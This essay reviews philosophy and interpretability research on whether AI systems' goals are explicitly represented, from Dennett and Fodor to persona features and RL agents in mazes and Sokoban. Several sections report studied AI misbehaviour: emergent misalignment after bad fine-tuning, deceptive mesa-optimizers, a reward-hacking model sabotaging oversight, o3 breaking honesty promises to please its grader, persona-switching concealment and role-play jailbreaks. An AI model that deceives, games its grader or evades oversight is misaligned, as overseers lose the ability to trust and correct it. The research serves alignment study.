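Even if the signal drives the agent's choices, researchers still have to find out what it responds to. In the planner, they could move one object at a time. Moving the star from (6, 3) to (2, 4) raises the score for ending at (2, 5) from −6 to −1, while moving the gem leaves the score unchanged. This method is practical in small game worlds such as Sokoban and Craftax, but it only tests properties that researchers think to vary. If every star they use is yellow, they can't tell whether the agent seeks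 stars or yellow things.

A high value also doesn't show whether the agent wants an outcome for its own sake. The delivery robot's value signal might rise as the robot approaches a charging point only because it needs power to reach the depot. The problem is more serious for the deceptive mesa-optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues describe, because its value signal during training could match that of an agent that had the intended goal.

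## Philosophical disputes over goals that are nowhere written down

A delivery robot that stores only the correct turn for each junction will reliably get back to its depot, but it isn't obvious that it has the goal of getting there. Philosophers argued decades ago over a similar case involving a chess program.

### A chess program and its queen

In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) recalled a chess program's designer complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early", even though it contained many levels of explicit representation. The tendency emerged from its other computations. The designer described it as a belief, but a goal that isn't explicitly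 represented raises the same problem.

Dennett used the case against Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking takes place in an inner language and that wanting something means having an internal symbol for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), such a symbol is a desire rather than a belief because of the part it plays in the person's computations. Dennett objected that people have far more beliefs than they could ever have internal symbols for. His readers, for example, already believed that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though the thought had probably never occurred to them.

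Dennett also imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's program models the mental processes of a woman called Mary. Sally's program is equivalent to Ruth's but does its computations differently, so Sally's delays and slips may not match Mary's. Dennett argued that both robots share Mary's beliefs and desires, because attributing them to the robots predicts the actions of both equally well. By the same argument, the thermostat with its dial glued at 20 and the thermostat with 20 in its biases have the same goal, even though the number is in different places.

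### Fodor's reply

In *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*, Fodor (1987) accepted Dennett's description of the chess program. He thought his theory could easily handle beliefs like the one about zebras, since people would produce the right symbol if the question came up. The chess program was harder because it actually operated on the queen rule without ever producing a symbol for it.

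Fodor also gave two reasons why such cases must exist. First, a computer can't run on written rules alone, because something has to carry them out. If all its principles were only written down, it would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard with the principles on it. Second, for any machine that follows a stored algorithm, there is a hard-wired machine that computes the same function without one. Moving a constant goal from a network's activations into its biases is a simple example of this.

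Fodor replied by separating the contents of thoughts from the rules that govern thinking. He argued that if a thought is a step in a mental process, its content must be explicitly represented, and he summed this up as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The rules that lead from one thought to the next can be explicit, but they don't have to be. The chess program must therefore represent the positions on the board, because its computations work on them. It needs a symbol for the queen rule only if it consults that rule as one of its steps, and Fodor assumed that it didn't.

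This concession makes the dispute much narrower than the motto suggests. In a neural network, Fodor's distinction is close to the one between activations and weights. Under his theory, Colognese's maze planner must represent the positions it simulates, but the rule that scores them can be built into the weights. So even though Fodor insisted on explicit representation, his theory gives no reason to expect the planner's goal to appear in its activations.

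### What each would say about an implicit goal

For Dennett, the delivery robot wants to return to its depot if saying so is a good way to predict what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that philosophers like Dennett avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers by also requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat with two hidden units is a doubtful case, because two short formulas already predict everything it does. A large trained network meets the requirement more easily, because nobody can work out its behaviour by reading through its weights.

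Fodor would first ask how the robot chooses its route. If it reasons from the depot's location to the next turn, it must explicitly represent the depot. If it only has a stored turn for each junction, Fodor would probably say that it acts in accordance with the goal without having a desire that causes its behaviour. He made a similar point about the planets, which move in accordance with Kepler's laws without representing them.

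Dennett and Fodor therefore disagree about whether to call the robot's tendency a desire, but both allow that a system can reliably bring about an outcome that it doesn't represent internally. If researchers searched the robot's activations and found no representation of the depot, Dennett would see no reason to stop attributing the goal to it, while Fodor would conclude only that the robot doesn't reason about the depot.

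Dennett's argument about Ruth and Sally covers only what the robots will do if no one changes their programs. This limit matters for interpretability. The two thermostats also behave identically, but it is easier to give the one with the dial a new target.

### Chalmers's log of thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers need to find a network's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Finding which concepts are active isn't enough, because a network with an active concept of an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might be trying to cause one. A description of an AI system in terms of propositional attitudes could include goals of both kinds.

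His long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would record another system's attitudes as they occur. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a particular time, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. He expects a neural network's occurrent attitudes to be in its activations and its dispositional ones to be in its weights.

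The target in the thermostat's biases doesn't fit either description very well, because it affects every decision the thermostat makes but never becomes an activation. A system may have infinitely many attitudes, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so one of Chalmers's suggestions is to log only the occurrent ones. For this thermostat, such a log would contain entries like "3 degrees too cold" and "4 degrees too hot", but never "20 degrees". The log could include the target under his other suggestions, which are to record the most significant attitudes or to search for those that meet some criterion.

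The rest of Chalmers's proposal doesn't require a goal to be a separate item. He says that a system can have attitudes without a language of thought, and that even a thermostat has goals in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. He would use a network's weights, structure and history as evidence, as well as its activations. He describes two principles for working out what a state represents, one based on the information the state carries and the other on how the system uses it. On the second principle, roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

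The use principle alone can leave the goal undetermined, because a different belief can make up for a different desire. The thermostat's first hidden unit computes max(0, 20 − T), where T is the room temperature, and 20 − T equals 22 − (T + 2). The thermostat can therefore be described as wanting 20 degrees and reading the temperature correctly, or as wanting 22 and taking every room to be 2 degrees warmer than it is. Both descriptions fit the same weights, so further study of the weights wouldn't decide between them. The information principle favours 20, because the input is 17 when the room is at 17 degrees. Chalmers notes that theories of content increasingly combine the two principles.

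A thermostat's goal is easy to identify because everyone knows what its input measures. With a language model, researchers might have to find out its beliefs before they could identify its goals. Chalmers also points out that probes suit beliefs better than goals. To train a probe for a belief about a board game, researchers can label each example by looking at the board, but they have no comparable source of labels for the network's goals.

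In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that internal features can be mapped onto beliefs and desires reliably enough, and want to ground interpretability in behaviour. But the thermostat's behaviour also doesn't settle whether its goal is 20 degrees or 22.

### Goals as an observer's model

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical than Chalmers. In their view, a goal is part of the model that an observer uses to predict a system. Several such models may work equally well, so nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed at a particular goal.

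Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern behavioural measures. One such measure, from Matt MacDermott and colleagues, rates an agent as directed at a goal to the extent that its choices resemble those of something optimising for it. Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so the measure gives the mouse a score of zero for seeking cheese, even if it would run straight to any cheese that appeared. This is a weakness in tests of behaviour, but also a reason to look inside the system, where whatever makes the mouse seek cheese is still present.

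Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect that to work either, because different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. They also cite experiments in which mice learned to track their progress through a task, and infer that the mice didn't need to represent the goal itself. The thermostat's hidden units similarly track the distance to a target they don't represent.

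### The experiment with 1,000 networks

In their own experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether classifiers could tell from the raw weights of up to 1,000 small linear networks which of two tasks each network had learned. Each task was to sort points from a different pair of Gaussian distributions. They made sure that a linear boundary could separate the points in either task, so that training would succeed. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers beat chance once there were enough networks for a meaningful result.

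The experiment only weakly supports the conclusion that networks don't encode goals directly. The networks sort points but don't act in an environment or bring anything about. One could just as naturally say that they all share the goal of sorting points correctly and differ only in which points they saw during training.

One can also test which task a network learned by running it on fresh points from both. If it sorts only one set well, its weights must determine which task it learned, and the classifiers failed to extract that information. If it sorts both sets well, the two supposed goals produce the same behaviour on these tasks, so it is unsurprising that the classifiers couldn't tell them apart.

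Information about which task a network was trained on can be very hard to extract from its raw weights. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the output depends on the input only through the product of the two sets of weights. Suppose a tiny network has one weight into its hidden unit and one out of it, and their product is 6 after training on one task and −6 after training on another. The first task might produce the weights (2, 3) or (−2, −3), and the second might produce (2, −3) or (−2, 3). Neither weight reveals the task on its own, and no linear classifier can sort all four pairs correctly, but the product of the two weights identifies the task.

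In larger networks, reordering the hidden units also changes the list of weights but not the output. With ten hidden units, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. A nonlinear classifier could in principle learn to ignore the order, but here it had at most 1,000 networks to learn from. Giving the classifiers the product of the weight matrices would be a useful control. If they then succeeded, the format of the weights would have caused the original failure. Methods for decomposing weights are also attempts to put them in a more readable form.

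Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' own biases might explain the result. They think the failure of both kinds of classifier suggests a deeper cause, but both kinds received the same raw numbers and could have failed for the same reason. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that "Absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

Their point about different mechanisms is a valid warning. A detector trained on one network may not work on another with the same goal, just as a map of Ruth's program would be a poor guide to Sally's. But that failure wouldn't show that neither network encodes its goal.

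### How finely to describe a goal

In their strongest argument, which doesn't depend on the experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could distinguish a goal described by n conditions from one described by the same conditions plus one more. A mouse that runs to cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, one ingredient of cheese, or to stop being hungry.

Suppose a delivery robot returns to a depot that is at a certain address, has a blue door and contains the charging points. "Return to that address", "go to the blue door" and "go to the charging points" all predict the same journeys. Researchers can tell these descriptions apart by repainting the door or moving the charging points, but they can always add another untested condition to the description. And if a condition would never change what the robot does, there may be no fact about whether it is part of the goal.

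If two descriptions of a network's goal predict different behaviour, researchers can test which is more accurate, so not every claim about goals is subjective. The network doesn't determine how detailed the description should be, but people often need only a coarse one. For example, researchers can move the cheese to find out whether an agent seeks cheese or the top-right corner, without deciding whether cream cheese counts as cheese.

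Finding an explicit goal variable wouldn't remove the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Chalmers notes that, on the most popular theories, what a mental state is about depends partly on the system's environment. If researchers found a vector in the robot's activations that controlled where it returned, they might label it "depot" when "blue door" would be more accurate. Writing other values into the vector and seeing where the robot went would help them correct the label. If the goal were spread across the robot's stored turns, they would have no such vector to change.

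## The view that language models build their goals from concepts they already represent

The delivery robot has a use for the concept of a depot only because training taught it to return to one. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text (pre-training) and only later learn to act as assistants (post-training). By the end of pre-training, a model has learned to predict text about people with almost every aim that anyone has written about. Post-training may therefore be able to reuse one of those aims instead of building a goal from nothing.

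*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model can't continue the story well without representing David's ambition. Characters' aims differ from story to story, so the model has to represent the current character's aim in its activations. In effect, pre-training produces a model with a representation of goals that can be set to different values.

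Post-training could then fix the model's representation of a character's aim at one value. Marks and colleagues expect training to favour this kind of reuse, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes. If they are right, researchers could train a probe on stories, where the characters' aims vary, and then use it to read the assistant's constant aim, just as a probe trained on the delivery robot's stops might identify its depot.

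This view predicts that a goal will appear as a feature only if the model keeps representing the goal in its activations, rather than having it built into the weights. The argument therefore depends on training usually adjusting how strongly an existing concept is active, on the assumption that this is the smaller change to the network.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate personas, and the one that users talk to the Assistant. In its formal version, the persona selection model treats pre-training as teaching a probability distribution over personas and post-training as updating it. When developers train a model to give response y to prompt x, any hypothesis h about the Assistant that predicted y gains weight, roughly according to Bayes' rule:

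P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h).

The result is still a distribution, so the Assistant's character can vary with the conversation. The theory also allows for new skills. For example, no character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach the model that the Assistant knows it.

Much of the evidence comes from a result that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code by training it further on a small set of examples. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a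 bank when they asked it for quick ways to make money.

The persona selection model explains this as a change in the probabilities a language model assigns to different kinds of character the Assistant could be. Suppose the language model initially assigns a 99% probability to a helpful Assistant and 1% to a malicious one, and that the helpful Assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. After one insecure training example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. After two, it is about 96%.

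The prediction depends heavily on which hypotheses are available. If the model also assigns a 5% probability to a careless Assistant that writes insecure code just as often as the malicious one, carelessness remains five times as probable as malice no matter how many examples follow. The theory could then have explained a merely careless model equally well. It would make a firm prediction only if someone estimated these probabilities before seeing the result.

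### Finding the villain

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the activations of the model as it was before post-training. For each latent, they compared the average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept 1,000 latents whose activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of these by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations. From the results, they selected the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

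The most effective latent was named "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the test prompts.

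According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting the direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal advice. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment back to 0%. Such a quick recovery is easier to explain if the earlier training had activated something the model already represented.

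In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

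Both studies chose their features by examining models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracted a small set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, and used random directions as a control. This is better evidence that the directions help cause the misalignment, since they can't be a by-product of it.

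Reweighting characters may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes testing this by repeating the fine-tuning while training the model to preserve how its other characters answer questionnaires, then checking whether the Assistant still turns malicious.

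### A style or a goal?

Although a villain has aims, several of the ten latents are hard to describe as aims. Four respond to forms of sarcasm, one to scathing reviews, and one to first-person narrative. Even the toxic persona latent made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character, and it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors.

Most of the test prompts are requests for opinions or advice, so a model can score as misaligned just by talking like a villain. To show that it had a villain's goal, researchers would need to put obstacles in its way and see whether it found another route to the same outcome. An OpenAI experiment with a model trained to cheat on coding problems comes a little closer to showing this. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona latent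 was more active.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits, which are also not quite goals. Marks and colleagues note that the vector for "evil" breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Someone who saw that these features were active might recognise the character without learning what, if anything, it is trying to achieve.

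Steering can also mislead, because an added vector may produce malice through a mechanism that the fine-tuned model never uses. OpenAI compares steering to a "blunt instrument", since steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short, whereas fine-tuning can change behaviour more subtly. Subtracting the vector from a misaligned model is a better test because it interferes with what that model is already doing. The partial failure with legal advice suggests that the toxic persona latent was only part of the mechanism there.

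### Features of the Assistant

*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, used the same comparison to show that bad-advice training also makes some latents less active. The latent whose activation fell most is usually active on instructional and explanatory text. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

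Removing these helpful latents from the original model often did little to make it malicious, whereas the toxic persona latent could push a model toward or away from misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the villainous latents as drivers of misalignment and the helpful ones as protection against it. A search that listed only the latents that became more active after training would miss the helpful ones, which became less active.

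The "assistant persona" latent is also the most active latent on the marker that opens each of the model's replies. A feature that stays fixed whenever the model answers might look like this, varying across web pages but switching on at the start of every reply. Researchers could interpret the latent because its dictionary was learned from text in which it varied. But it appeared to represent something closer to ChatGPT's usual tone than to an objective.

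Anthropic describes a broader measure, the "assistant axis". Researchers prompted three open-weight models to play 275 characters and recorded their activations. The axis is the average difference between the Assistant's activations and those of the other characters. It lines up with the direction along which the characters differ most, with consultants and analysts near the Assistant's end and ghosts and hermits at the other. The researchers found a very similar axis in the models before post-training, where it was associated with therapists and coaches.

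Steering away from the Assistant's end made the models more willing to take on other identities. Persona-based jailbreaks are prompts that use role-play to get round a model's safeguards. Limiting how far activations could stray from their normal range cut harmful responses to these prompts by about half, without hurting performance on capability tests. Models also drifted along the axis without any jailbreak, particularly in therapy-like conversations and discussions of their own nature, so their position on it isn't firmly fixed.

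The axis measures how much a model resembles its usual Assistant, but not what goals that Assistant has. An assistant with a hidden objective might sound as much like a consultant as an honest one does.

### Goals that belong to no character

Even a complete account of the Assistant's aims could miss a goal of the system as a whole. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to have Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up, and Bob would truthfully say he didn't know.

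With the second solution, the system conceals information even though neither character is deceptive. A search of its activations for a deception feature might find nothing, because the concealment is in the rule that chooses between Alice and Bob, and that rule could be entirely in the weights. Marks and colleagues describe a similar system that keeps users engaged by switching personas, none of which has engagement as its goal.

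They are unsure how often real models work like this. The possibilities range from a neutral simulator, where every goal belongs to a character, to a model that has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that stopped just before a coin landed. Heads would lead to a task the model preferred, and tails to one it strongly disliked. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the version without post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So the preference affects text that isn't in the Assistant's voice, but it could belong to the underlying model or be an Assistant trait that carries over into other text.

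### What long reinforcement learning adds

Reuse is most plausible when post-training is brief. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues warn that more extensive training might change a model's representations too much for their method to work. A dictionary trained on the original model would also tend to describe any new concept in terms of old ones. Marks and colleagues add that reused features may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

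Several studies have compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, found that reinforcement learning largely preserved the original features, while training on worked examples quickly introduced many specialised ones. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the largest changes in a small model trained on mathematics were in about ten features, which mostly concerned formatting. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% achieved by reinforcement learning.

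Du and colleagues also found that removing a set of arithmetic features from the trained model clearly hurt its accuracy, but setting those features to a fixed level in the original model recovered only about 6 percentage points of a 34-point gain. The trained model kept the features active as it wrote, while in the original they faded. If a goal worked the same way, researchers might find all the features that make it up and still be unable to install it with one constant vector.

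Training does seem to create some new features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) found that one feature, present only in the trained model, was enough to produce the maximum steering effect on tool use. But tool use is a skill, and a model can gain skills without gaining a new goal.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long run of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned copies on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. In some documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In others, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred completing the task. They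 then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to do what the grader rewarded had therefore become much stronger during training.

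This tendency may still use a concept the model already represents, though it probably doesn't come from an existing villain character. Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to represent its grader, users and developer. A model that puts its grader's preferences first would then resemble Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizer that "points to" its training objective. The grader's current preferences would be in the activations, while the pointer might be in the weights.

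Activations also provide some evidence for this view. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5, and that steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. This shows that the model was using the representation, but a deceptive mesa-optimizer would also use it, whatever its final goal.

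Reinforcement learning can also override a character that developers have deliberately trained. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model a set of rules and then rewarded it for breaking one of them. The earlier training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. By the end, 92% of the model's harmful answers followed reasoning in which it argued that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for a model without the character training. The rules still shaped the model's reasoning, even though they no longer determined its choices. Features related to the rules might therefore be active even in a model that is breaking them.

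Marks and colleagues accept that a network can have goals that no character holds, because networks that began with random weights, and so had no characters to reuse, have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. They expect much more post-training to create more opportunities for such goals, although they hadn't noticed their theory becoming less accurate as post-training grew during 2025.

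## What was found inside small agents trained by reinforcement learning

Small agents that play simple games start from random weights, so any goals they have must come from reinforcement learning. Researchers can inspect these agents far more closely than a language model. They have looked for goals in an agent that searches mazes for cheese, in one that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, and in one that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. In each game, part of what the agent aims for stays fixed while the rest changes with the input.

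### The maze solver

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze solver with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues then looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million weights, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

Mini and colleagues first studied how the agent chooses, using about 5,000 mazes with a junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always predicting that the agent would go to the cheese was right in 71.4% of them. A regression on three distances was right in 82.4%, mainly because the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues, as shard theory would predict.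 But a single fixed rule that weighs cheese against corner by distance could produce the same choices.

Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that track the cheese's position. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The effects were much smaller when averaged over every square of a maze. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the replacement came from a random maze and by 0.88% when the cheese's position matched, compared with 0.5% to 0.6% for 11 randomly chosen channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than they would expect if the channels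 tracked only the cheese.

Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese, aimed the agent at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to that square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

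These figures are averages per move, not success rates for whole routes. At a mean of 0.647 per move, the agent has only about a 1.3% chance (0.647¹⁰) of making every move correctly on a ten-move route, although it might still arrive after a detour. The edits worked less well for squares further from the path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

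### A location without a preference

The 11 channels hold the cheese's location, which changes from maze to maze. Another experiment by Mini and colleagues suggests that the channels don't also hold a goal of reaching the cheese. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with the cheese present and with it absent. Subtracting this vector usually made the agent behave as if there were no cheese. Adding it when the cheese was already present did not make the agent pursue the cheese more strongly, although the signal may already have been as strong as the network could use. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. These edits seem to change where the network registers cheese rather than its goal.

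The finding closest to a preference was a "top-right vector". The researchers altered a maze so that the agent could get further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector to the network's activations drew the agent more strongly to the corner, and Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner. If the vector controlled that priority, one might expect subtracting it to make the agent less likely to go there, but it did not.

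Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze solvers, each with the cheese confined to a corner region of a different size. The two trained with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares, while the others sometimes did. How readily an agent pursues distant cheese therefore depends on its training, and its weights stay the same in every maze. Someone who found a channel that tracked cheese would still have to work out how the later layers use that information.

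### When the target changes during the game

In a related maze game called Heist, the agent has to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem, so its target changes during play. Researchers trained a small network on this game and found that the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. A linear probe could identify the current target with up to 99.3% accuracy.

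The researchers could also change the agent's target. In a maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. Strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit, and these fade as it collects each object. Adding 4.8 probably makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone.

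The order of the keys is the same in every game, and the agent largely keeps to it even when nothing blocks its way to the gem. The offsets change which object the agent pursues next, but unreliably. In the same layer, no offset made the agent take the red key first more than 52% of the time or the gem first more than 3% of the time, and it is hard to predict which object an offset will select. So the activations represent the current target, but nobody has found a variable that represents the order.

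Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied constant preferences like these by observing behaviour. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They gave every object a score s, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

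P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The agents ranked objects fairly consistently, even though each maze in their training had contained only one object. Scores fitted to their choices between some pairs of objects predicted the more common choice in other pairs with 89.73% accuracy. If object A scores 1 point more than B, and B 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

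Brown and Young could also predict these rankings from an agent's training history, using a model with only a few variables. The study doesn't look for those variables inside the networks. But it does provide many agents whose preferences are known and differ, which would be useful to anyone trying to find a preference in the weights.

### The Sokoban player's plans

Sokoban requires more foresight than finding cheese. The player has to push boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, studied a network with 1.28 million weights that learned the game from rewards. It gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for each box it removed from a target and 0.1 for every step. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations from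 one move to the next. It solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move.

The network has 96 channels, each a grid laid over the level. Taufeeque and colleagues call 59 of them path channels, because together they hold the agent's plan. For example, if a "box right" channel is highly active at some square, the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while others cover steps up to about 50 ahead. This lets the network plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

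The researchers tested whether the path channels store the plan by erasing those channels' memory. They replaced the activations with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting from a blank state. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, whereas doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

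Taufeeque and colleagues could also change the agent's next move by editing the channels. Edits to the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on earlier probes. For the agent's own movements, channel edits worked 53.2% of the time and probe-based edits 20.7%. They think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that were merely correlated with the plan. The researchers later found path channels in four more networks they had trained separately.

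The plan changes with every level, as do the target positions, which the network marks in a few other channels. But on every level, the agent's goal includes putting boxes on targets and taking few steps.

### Why the agent takes the shorter path

A planner could account for the penalty on each step by adding up the penalties along each route. A 7-step route loses 0.7 points and a 13-step route loses 1.3, so the planner would take the 7-step route. The Sokoban network usually takes the shorter route too, but it doesn't seem to compare lengths.

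The network first marks short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets. Its kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square, then extend each piece into the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Other kernels make the path turn when it meets an obstacle. A wall produces negative activations that travel back along a failed path and weaken it. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one dominates.

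Each application of a kernel can extend a path by only one square. If both ends of a path grow at that rate, the two ends of a 7-square path meet after four rounds, and those of a 13-square path after seven. By then, the shorter path has grown stronger and begun to suppress the longer one. The preference for shorter paths therefore comes from how the kernels build paths, and the path channels don't record which path is shorter or that shorter is better.

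Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation on a level with a 13-square path on the left and a 7-square path on the right. They drew both paths into the network's starting activations, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because that path reached the target with a stronger activation. When they instead omitted the last three squares of the left path and the last two of the right, the network chose the shorter path. An agent that compared total lengths would have chosen the 7-square path both times.

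This was a single hand-built level with an artificial starting state, so the kernels are the main evidence for the mechanism. Path length may still affect another part of the network. During training, a separate output estimates future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect it counts the active squares in the path channels. But the agent doesn't use this estimate to choose its moves.

Someone could label every path channel correctly and describe each plan in detail without learning that the agent prefers short routes. The penalty for a step is the same for every input, like the thermostat's built-in target, so no activation has to represent it. Finding the preference requires studying the kernels or running an experiment like this one.

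The kernels also explain why the agent fails on some large levels. It trained only on 10 × 10 grids, where paths are short, and its path activations fade over longer distances. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 let it solve a zigzag level as large as 25 × 25, whereas before it had failed on anything larger than 15 × 15. With a factor of 1.4, its plan for one 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop. These edits change how far ahead the agent can plan but leave its goal unchanged. A more direct test of the explanation would be to edit the kernels so that the agent prefers long routes.

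### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Before this work, one of the researchers, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, suggested in a 2023 talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, that a planning network would contain candidate plans and evaluations of how good they were. He hoped that probes could detect them.

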